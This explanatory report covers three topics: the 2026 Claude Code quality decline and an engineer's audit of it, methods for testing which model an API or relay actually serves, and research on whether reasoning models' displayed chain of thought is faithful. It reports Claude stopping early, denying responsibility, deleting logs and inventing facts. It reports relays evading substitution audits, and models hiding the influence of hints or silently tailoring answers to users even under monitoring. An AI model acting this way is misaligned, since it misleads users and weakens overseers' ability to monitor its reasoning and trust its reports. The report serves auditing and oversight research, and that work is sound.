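Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When complaints continued, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests to see what each line did. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, in version 2.1.116. Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, which may be why the limit hurt performance.

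During these four days, nearly all users could only wait. A few programmers had learned to edit Claude Code's system prompt on their own computers, but they would have had to guess which line was at fault. A 3 per cent drop across a large set of tasks is also far too small for one person to notice in a few days of work.

### Stella Laurenzo's audit

In early April, before Anthropic had found all of these causes, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, posted a long complaint on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying that her team had searched months of its own logs to understand why Claude had become worse at complex engineering since February. According to TechRadar, she wrote that every senior engineer on the team had had similar experiences.

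A collaborator put the full audit online. benvanik (2026) explains in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* that Claude produced the analysis from his data. The analysis covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions between 30 January and 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks (blocks of reasoning).

One measure was how many files Claude read per edit. In the early sessions it read related code and tests before changing anything, while in March it often opened one file and started editing.

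| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The first two measures count what Claude did, so they do not depend on anyone's impressions, but the comparison still has weaknesses. The percentages in the table imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period, compared with about 15,000 in the last. Most of the detailed logs for January were missing because Claude had deleted them. The engineer also went from running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February to running five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. Some of that later work may have needed less reading.

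Another of the audit's figures is less convincing. The engineer had written a script that intervened whenever Claude tried to stop early, deny responsibility for a failure or ask for permission it didn't need. It did so 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But he had added each of the phrases that triggered the script after a particular incident, so it is not surprising that it caught nothing earlier.

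The audit concluded that Claude had started to reason less. This was difficult to measure because Claude Code began hiding the text of the reasoning in early March, and by 12 March none of it appeared in the logs. Each block of reasoning still carried a signature, a string of characters that the software attaches to it. In 7,146 blocks with both a signature and visible reasoning, the lengths of the two had a correlation of 0.971. Judging by signature length, the typical block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by the end of the month and about 600 by mid-March.

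The audit also tied the decline in quality to the hiding of the reasoning, because users had independently reported the problem on 8 March, the day the share of hidden blocks passed half. It asked Anthropic to publish the amount of reasoning behind each response, so that customers could monitor the amount even if they could not read the reasoning.

### Anthropic's answers

Cherny replied on GitHub and posted the same answer on Hacker News under the username bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much Claude reasoned. He added that the logs on a user's computer would no longer contain the reasoning text, so Claude might have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning when it analysed them.

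This is a good objection to the link between hidden reasoning and poor quality, but it weakens the rest of the audit less. The file counts did not use the reasoning text, and the estimated fall in reasoning began in February, when the text was still visible. Cherny himself named two changes that could have reduced reasoning: the lower default effort, and adaptive thinking, which arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model decide how long to reason.

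A few hours later, Cherny read five conversations in which Claude had gone wrong, all submitted by one user in the same discussion. Anthropic's records confirmed that this user had been using high effort throughout. But Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented things, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off while his team investigated. The user tried it and reported similar problems.

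The user could see that the version number was false, but only Anthropic could see that Claude had skipped its reasoning at that point. Even with that information, Anthropic's first suggestion did not solve the problem.

Anthropic's report of 23 April supports part of Laurenzo's diagnosis. Claude reasoned less by default from 4 March, and from 26 March it also lost earlier reasoning. But the dates do not match well. In the audit, file reads per edit dropped from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the week after, before any of the three changes Anthropic listed. The reasoning bug affected only the last few days of the audit's data, and the length limit came after the data ended.

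Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better, but Anthropic did not count it among the three causes. It arrived together with a new model, so one cannot tell from the logs which of the two caused the drop. The engineer's larger workload came mostly in March, so it does not obviously explain the February drop either.

The account of the causes also comes from Anthropic. Users could see the default effort in a menu, and determined users could find the system prompt in the software on their computers. They cannot confirm that the servers worked normally or that there was no fourth fault. Many suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and rationing it. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company conceded that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but Anthropic has repeatedly denied degrading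 its models on purpose.

The audit compared different hours of the day for signs of rationing. Its estimates of reasoning length were low at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time, when many Americans are online. But reasoning was on average shorter outside working hours than during them, and the highest estimate, for 1 a.m., came from only 13 blocks. This is poor evidence for rationing, but it does not rule it out.

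Outside measurements are inconclusive. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of coding tasks. Two older Claude models scored 51 and 50 per cent in the same tests, so these figures are weak evidence of a sudden decline. The head of another security firm, TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code, far more than the 3 per cent in Anthropic's test of the prompt.

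Anthropic's admission deserves some credence because it was embarrassing. According to Nolan, the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It then admitted three mistakes of its own and reset all subscribers' usage limits.

### What makes a report useful

A provider cannot treat every complaint as proof of a fault. Axios mentions habituation, in which people get used to a product that once amazed them and begin to notice its flaws, so it seems worse even though nothing has changed. A user who writes "Claude has become stupid" could be reacting to habituation, a run of bad luck or a real bug. Anthropic credits the discovery of the 2026 problems to people who used its feedback command or posted specific examples that its staff could reproduce.

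If a user who found Thai text in an English answer in August 2025 reports the time and time zone, engineers can compare her report with a list of recent changes. The model's name and version narrow the search, as does the product she used, because this fault did not occur on Amazon's or Google's service. Her report is more useful if it includes her exact question, any files, the earlier conversation, the answer she expected and a copy of the one she received. It also helps to repeat the question in new conversations and report how often the fault appears, such as three times in ten, rather than writing that "it keeps happening".

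A useful fault report on Claude Code includes the program version, the model version and the effort setting. Anthropic released 2.1.113 on 17 April 2026 and 2.1.114 the next day, so "last week's version" could mean several releases. In late March, the most useful detail would have been that the user had just returned to an old session, but few people would have thought to mention it.

Sending the conversation itself partly solves this problem, because staff can look for details that the user did not know were important. Cherny says that the /bug command shows staff the conversation and none of the user's other code. The conversation may still contain code that Claude read, so an employee working on confidential software should check her employer's rules first.

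Developers of other AI systems want similar information. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers need to know which model and version the person used, how they accessed it and where they were, since local laws can matter. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but either omit the other details or leave them to an open text field.

### The proposal for a standard form

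In 2025, Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues from Stanford and other institutions had already proposed a more orderly system for reporting AI flaws. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) reports that they wanted to borrow from computer security, where companies often invite outsiders to look for weaknesses and sometimes pay them. Longpre said that reports about AI tended either to disappear into a developer's inbox or to become a public shaming on social media.

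The group recommended a standard report for AI flaws, with rules of good conduct for the people who look for them. It asked companies to promise not to sue or ban outsiders who test their systems in good faith. It also proposed a coordination centre that would pass reports to all the companies concerned and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them.

The standard report now exists as FLARE-AI, a free online form. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. People who file reports wanted short forms, but those who receive them wanted detail. FLARE-AI has six required fields and shows others, up to about 30 in total, only when they are relevant.

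Carnegie Mellon University, whose software security experts took part in the project, says that anyone can fill in the FLARE-AI form and choose to send the result to developers, government agencies or databases of AI incidents. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more. But when they released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration and delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Users had to download the report and send it to any other recipients themselves.

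There has been less progress on the other two recommendations. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard promise of legal protection for AI research. It covers only systems belonging to organisations that adopt it (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so a researcher has to check each company before she starts. FLARE-AI does part of the coordination centre's job by preparing one report for many recipients, but a public record of repairs would require developers to report back.

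FLARE-AI is most useful for flaws that several companies share, such as a prompt that gets past the safety rules of many models. Claude's misrouted requests and deleted reasoning were problems in Anthropic's systems that only Anthropic could have fixed. For faults like these, the product's feedback button is usually the better choice because it sends the conversation directly to the company that holds the matching records.

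## Testing which model answers through an API

A firm that requests a model by name through an API pays that model's price and gets back text that does not prove which model wrote it. The text could have come from a compressed copy, a smaller model or another company's model, and the firm might notice only that the answers seemed worse.

### Why another model may reply

A provider can save money by using a cheaper model for some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. The provider may serve a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, use a smaller model from the same family, or send requests to a less busy variant when demand is high. Faults can have a similar effect, as in 2025, when Anthropic sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers.

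Relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models, are probably the most tempted to substitute a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists March 2026 prices of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.20 for the budget model GLM-4.7-Flash. A relay that charged for Opus and served GLM would keep nearly all the money.

With disclosed routing, a company tells customers that its software chooses among several models, so they can decide whether the service is worth its price. Covert substitution can be technically identical, but it misleads customers who paid for one named model and received another.

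### How ChatGPT chooses a model

ChatGPT is the best-known example of disclosed routing. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, OpenAI soon let users override the automatic choice, and hovering over the Regenerate button showed which model had answered.

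The Decoder reports that in 2026 OpenAI replaced the model names at the top of the menu with Instant, Thinking and Pro, and moved the automatic switch to a Configure menu. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA* says that most users never open such settings, and that two people with identical screens could be using different models. OpenAI warned that in the GPT-5.5 version, the app might not show that Instant had passed a request to Thinking if the reasoning was brief. Administrators of company accounts could also redirect these requests to a smaller model, Thinking mini, but employees could still select the full model by hand if their company had enabled it.

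OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a menu where paying users choose a model and how long it should think. Someone who selects GPT-5.6 Sol stays on it, while "Latest" switches to newer models. "GPT-6" refers to GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level. People on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan get GPT-5.6 Luna, even when they press the Think button for a harder question.

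Some switches still happen automatically. When a paying user reaches a limit on thinking, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model". On the $200 plan, it moves from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 once the weekly allowance runs out. Business customers can choose whether Instant may automatically think for longer.

OpenAI discloses all this, but on a help page that users have to find. It has also tried to make quick and slow answers more similar in tone, so that more effort does not feel like a different mode. OpenAI presents this as an improvement, and for most people it probably is, but it makes it harder for users to tell from the style that a different model is answering.

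### Four simple checks

Cai and colleagues examined several ways to check a model's identity. The easiest is to ask the model what it is, which anyone with a chat window can do. They asked several models such questions 500 times each. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5 per cent of the time, so a compressed copy passes this check. A provider can also add a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA", which made models from other companies misidentify themselves in most cases.

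A customer can instead compare scores on a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. This requires only the model's text answers, a trustworthy published score and enough money to ask many questions. Compression often changes the score too little to notice. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its compressed copy scored 77.8. On a set of difficult science questions, the compressed copy scored higher, 33.2 against 29.6 per cent. A provider can also blame a low score on its temperature setting if it doesn't disclose it. A dishonest provider can recognise well-known questions and send only those to the genuine model.

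Comparing distributions of outputs takes more access. The auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, with the same settings, and measures how much the answers resemble one another. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the API, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the trusted copy, and *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, the difference between the sources is

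*D* = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

If both sources run the same model, *D* should be close to zero. Software estimates how large a difference chance alone can produce by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating *D*. In Cai and colleagues' tests, this method rarely detected compressed copies of smaller models. It detected copies of larger models more often, but did no better than chance when only 20 per cent of the answers came from the compressed copy. Different server software can also make the same model look like a different one.

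The most sensitive check uses the probabilities a model gives to each token, which some APIs return with the text. The auditor needs the model's weights to calculate what the probabilities should be, so this does not work for closed models such as Claude. Of 11 providers that Cai and colleagues compared in March 2025, four returned no probabilities. Even honest providers can return values slightly different from the auditor's because of their hardware and software. For the same reason, an auditor cannot verify a model by switching off the randomness and looking for identical answers. When Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 questions, the API's answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model.

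### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, wanted a test that a dishonest provider would find hard to recognise. It uses ordinary questions and sends each one to the API only once. The auditor still needs a genuine copy of the model on her own hardware. The test then works as follows:

1. The auditor takes 100 questions from real conversations with ChatGPT. She sends each question once to the API and 100 times to her own copy.
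2. She scores every answer with her copy. For each token in the answer, she finds its place in the copy's list of candidates, where 1 is the most probable, and takes the logarithm. The score is the average of these logarithms, so an answer made entirely of first choices scores 0 and unusual words raise the score.
3. For each question, she calculates where the API's answer ranks among the 100 answers from her copy. If *b* of them have a lower score, *e* have the same score, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, the rank is *r* = (*b* + *ue*) / 100.
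4. She sorts the ranks from all *n* questions and measures how far they are from being evenly spread between 0 and 1:

 *ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]².

5. If the genuine model would produce such a large *ω*² less than 5 per cent of the time, she concludes that the models differ.

If the API runs the genuine model, its answer is one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to rank anywhere among the other 100. About ten of the 100 ranks should then fall between 0.9 and 1. If 30 do, the API is returning unusual words too often.

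Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a compressed copy of the model. The table gives the chance of detection, averaged over that range.

| Model | Compressed to | Rank test | Comparison of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 bits | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 bits | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 bits | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 bits | 13.2% | 15.8% |
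| Mistral 7B | 8 bits | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 bits | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The rank test was useless against the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, where it did no better than a test that raised the alarm at random 5 per cent of the time. It was much better at detecting hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, with average scores between 86 and 90 per cent.

The researchers also tried the test on commercial services. It flagged Llama at two providers, Nebius and Novita, in more than 96 per cent of trials. For Mistral on Hugging Face's service, the comparison of outputs flagged the model in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19 per cent. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored it, the comparison of outputs flagged the model in 21 per cent of trials.

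### Honest providers also differ

Honest providers choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them, and each choice changes the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted the rank test and the comparison of outputs to tolerate a range of settings that honest providers might use. With 200 requests, neither test then detected a provider that sent 10 per cent of them to another model.

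A provider's settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model leaves a few that look strange individually. TokenRhythm's method therefore first finds the temperature at which the batch as a whole looks most normal, then counts the answers whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations above what is expected.

The method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. When 10 per cent of requests were substituted, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Detection rates could vary sharply for the same substitute. When an older version of Qwen handled 25 per cent of requests, the method detected it between 73 and 98 per cent of the time in three settings, but only 7 per cent of the time in a fourth, where the answers came from the developer's own platform under its default settings.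 A company ran these tests on its own method, using simulated substitution, and the method again needs the model's weights.

For closed models, the auditor has to use the official API as the reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and 250 requests are enough to compare these patterns. The requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents in total. *AgentProv* (2026) similarly compares which tools a model chooses for a task, and it told the models apart in all 630 pairs tested.

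Miao and colleagues warn that testers cannot determine the cause of a mismatch from the mismatch alone. A relay may have added a system prompt or a web search to the genuine model, and for some models even a small change of settings triggered an alarm.

Fang and colleagues reduce this problem by asking about obscure numerical facts near the limit of a model's knowledge. A model might, for example, always give the same wrong year for the opening of a minor bridge, while other models give different years. The auditor stores the official model's answers, measures how often that model's answers differ from one another, and checks whether the relay's answers differ from the stored ones significantly more often. In 30 trials with genuine models under different settings, this method raised no false alarms, while the comparison of outputs raised 29.

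### Audits of commercial services

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced the method of comparing outputs. Zhu and colleagues credit them with showing that the method could flag public services whose answers differed from those of the published weights. Two audits in 2026 looked mainly at resellers of closed models.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied what it calls shadow APIs, which sell access to models in regions where the official provider does not, without documenting where the requests go. It found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. In a closer audit of three services and 24 endpoints (each endpoint is one model as offered by one service), 11 endpoints appeared to run a different model from the one advertised. On two of the services, for example, the model sold as GPT-5 answered like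 GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

The true number may be lower. Zhang and colleagues identified the models with a tool called LLMmap, which wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3 per cent of the time in their own controlled tests. Fang and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine endpoints, though they were promoting their own method. Some of the mismatches also make little commercial sense, such as one service's GPT-5 mini looking like the more expensive GPT-5.

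A service can pass an identity check and still give poor answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's official API but only about 37 per cent through each of the three shadow APIs, yet LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three. Either LLMmap was wrong or something else about the services made the answers worse.

Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six relay platforms. Six of the seven were for Claude models, and two were close to the threshold. The clearest case was a relay whose Claude Opus 4.6 answers differed from the stored ones 47.9 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for the official model. Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one. This fits the idea that some relays save money by using cheaper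 models, but the test cannot confirm it.

Neither audit shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google secretly substitutes models in its own API. Zhang and colleagues excluded official APIs, and tests of closed models use the official service as the reference, so anyone running them has to trust it. If the official provider changed the model, the relay's answers would usually change too.

Relays can also evade the tests. In Fang and colleagues' simulations, a cheap substitute had to handle at least 15 to 34 per cent of requests, depending on the models, before two rounds of questions detected it 95 per cent of the time. A relay that recognises the questions can send them to the genuine model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate the pattern auditors look for.

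### How many questions a quality test takes

Most customers care more about correct answers than about the name of the model. The following example is an illustration. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of a firm's questions correctly, and the firm wants to detect a fall to 77 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall. The number of questions it needs before and after the change is approximately

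*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares of correct answers. The value 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. With *p*₁ = 0.80 and *p*₂ = 0.77, the firm needs about 2,900 questions on each side.

In its worst hour, Anthropic misrouted 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. If the fault affects only that share of requests, the average falls by 0.16 × 3 = 0.48 percentage points. The firm then needs about 110,000 questions on each side, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. A fault that lasts a few hours will end before the firm finishes testing.

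The identity tests need only about 200 requests because they use much more information from each answer than whether it is right or wrong. But the firm could not use them to find out whether the new answers are worse.

### What different people can find out

People who use only an app can read the model's label, check their settings and notice a drastic change. They cannot run most of these tests because, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes, they see a fixed interface and cannot control how it generates text. Users who have an API account and can program can compare a relay with the official service for a few cents. A clear mismatch would be a good reason to stop using the relay, even if they never learn the cause.

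A large customer can also keep several thousand of its own questions with known answers and run them regularly, which lets it detect a change that affects every request and lowers its score by a few points. If it uses an open-weight model, it can run a genuine copy for comparison. It can ask for its contract to specify the exact version and compression, and it may be important enough for the provider to investigate its complaints. But it too will usually miss a small loss of quality in a minority of requests.

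An outside auditor can test many services, repeat the tests on different dates and publish the results. She can show that a service differs from a reference and perhaps estimate how many requests are affected. To find out why, she needs the provider's records or some other proof of what ran on the server.

### Proof from the hardware

Providers could make audits easier with little effort by publishing their exact model versions, compression and default settings. They could also return token probabilities, although Cai and colleagues note that a dishonest provider could supply genuine ones only when it suspects an audit.

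Hardware can provide stronger evidence of which model is running. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents the server's operator cannot secretly change. The hardware calculates a hash of the software and weights, a short code that changes if any part of them changes, and signs it with a key built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the advertised model. The proof also has to be tied to the customer's connection, or a relay could show a valid signature and send the request somewhere else.

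Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Handling one request at a time, the protected version produced 99 tokens per second instead of 117, about 15 per cent fewer. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a commercial service works, throughput fell by only about 3 per cent, although the first token took 16 per cent longer to appear. These figures may not hold for a much larger model spread over many chips. Providers would also need suitable hardware, and outsiders would need to be able to inspect the serving software. Purely mathematical proofs don't require special hardware but are still very slow for large models.

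A company with a closed model could publish the model's hash without publishing the weights. Customers who trusted the chip's manufacturer would then know that they were using the same model as yesterday, or the one an auditor had examined, but not whether it worked properly. The compiler error that made Claude discard its most likely word in 2025 could have passed such a check, because the signature only confirms that the server is running the approved software, including any bugs in it.

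## Reading a model's displayed reasoning

Proving which model answered a question doesn't show a customer how the model reached its answer. Many products display reasoning that seems to explain this, but users can supervise a model by reading this reasoning only if it reports what actually influenced the answer and they notice the mistakes in it.

### How a model produces reasoning text

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before its reply. It produces them token by token, like any other text, and can build on results it has already written. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Claude restates the question, tries different approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. OpenAI says its models may generate a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one problem.

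In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude looks for the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462. The displayed reasoning includes three lines of working:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21, the last nonzero remainder. Anyone who knows the method can check each line, and the answer is correct however Claude found it. But if a user asks whether to accept a job offer, no calculation can settle the question, and she has to trust that the displayed reasoning includes the considerations that determined Claude's advice.

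A model's displayed reasoning may not include everything that influenced its answer. The model can draw on the whole request when it writes the reply, so a remark in the request can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut Claude's reasoning short, reworded it or added mistakes to it. How much the answer depended on the reasoning text varied greatly from task to task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that some leading models can also do part of their reasoning without any readable text.

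### What providers show

Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning through its API. A different model writes a summary, which Anthropic says preserves the key ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return this summary by default, but from Opus 4.7 onward the API returns no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. Customers pay for all the reasoning tokens either way. On several recent models, Claude may refuse a request to write out its internal reasoning in the reply.

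Anthropic says it summarizes the reasoning to prevent misuse, and that leaving the text out lets the reply start sooner. The guide does not specify the misuse, but one likely concern is that a competitor could use the raw text to train its own model.

OpenAI's API does not return raw reasoning either, although it reports how many reasoning tokens the customer is paying for. Developers can request a summary, but they do not always receive one. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, JD42 reported that the "concise" setting had stopped returning text. Google offers optional summaries of Gemini's thinking, which it describes as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". Google's Japanese guide to the feature, *Gemini の思考*, warns that a summary may be missing, for example when the thinking involves images.

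Open-weight models are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can get the full reasoning of the company's open-weight models, and says that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

Developers control these API settings, so a patient using a hospital's chatbot sees only the reasoning that the hospital's software passes on. If she sees a summary, a missing detail could mean that the model never considered it, that the model considered it without writing it down, or that the summary left it out. The dispute over whether Claude Code had begun to reason less in early 2026 was hard to settle partly because the program had stopped showing its reasoning.

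### Anthropic's hint experiment

In 2025 Anthropic published *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, an experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both of which now have successors. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, and looked for cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. They then checked whether the reasoning in those cases mentioned the hint.

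Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, but answers C when the question comes with a note that a professor favours C. The note probably caused the change. If the model's reasoning mentions the professor, it is faithful, meaning that it reports what influenced the answer. If it gives only chemical grounds for C, a reader will think that the model worked out the answer independently.

Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so a long and careful explanation did not indicate honesty. In another part of the study, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for following hints. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

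### Newer measurements

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases involving hints in the text, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

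| Hint | Text added to the question | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | The model chose this option in a previous conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags give this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grading system | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer key | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% |

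The sixth category changed the order of the options instead of adding text, and it influenced too few answers for a useful comparison.

The two hints with the lowest rates also most resemble ordinary conversation. People often tell a chatbot what their doctor thinks, or remind it of what it said yesterday. A user who suspects that such a remark has swayed the answer can ask the same question in a new chat without it. This tests the remark's influence directly, whereas the displayed reasoning may omit that influence. A single changed answer could still be due to chance.

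These percentages are less precise than they look. Young had a language model decide whether each piece of reasoning acknowledged the hint. A second method, which searched for keywords before consulting other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. The two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent respectively for Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in Anthropic's experiment, and Young suggests that the difference is due to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The higher figures of 2026 therefore do not prove that reasoning has become more honest.

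Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hints. On average, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts contained such words, compared with about 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, though an answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include it. Either way, a user who sees only the answer misses most of these mentions.

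*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to everyday use, in which an assistant with access to a person's email may learn her political views and adjust its answers to suit them. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with information about the user's preferences. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

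They then measured how often an answer followed the preference while the reasoning said nothing about tailoring the answer to it. If *f* is the share of answers that follow the preference, and *v* is the share of those whose reasoning admits the tailoring, the rate of silent tailoring is

*f* × (1 − *v*).

For example, if half the answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning discloses this in 60 per cent of those, then 20 per cent of all answers follow the preference without disclosure. Some of these may match it by coincidence rather than tailoring, although the researchers reduced this risk by counting only questions on which the model took no firm side when it had no information about the user.

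All 15 models admitted tailoring to a preference less often when they had to infer it than when a summary stated it. They also admitted it less often when the same text came from a tool instead of the user's message, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. This is a problem for users because they may not know what the assistant has read through a tool, such as an old email.

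Reasoning can also mislead without any planted information. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) altered prompts to test what affects a model's choices, and found cases in which the reasoning named the wrong cause or left out an important part of the decision.

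Young and Gema and colleagues could run their tests because open-weight models expose their full reasoning. Outsiders who repeat the tests on Claude or OpenAI's hosted models get at most a summary of the reasoning, so they depend heavily on what the companies report. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Would people catch errors in a fully visible model?

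If providers solved this problem, users could see exactly how a model reached its answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a version of this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using models simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people recruited online in the United States estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

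The simplest model used two facts about each apartment:

price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet.

Some participants saw this formula with its numbers, and others saw only the predicted price. Other groups had a version that used eight facts, with the formula either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

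The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment, which is an obvious weakness. The researchers therefore included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. Anyone who could see the formula had all the information needed to spot the mistake.

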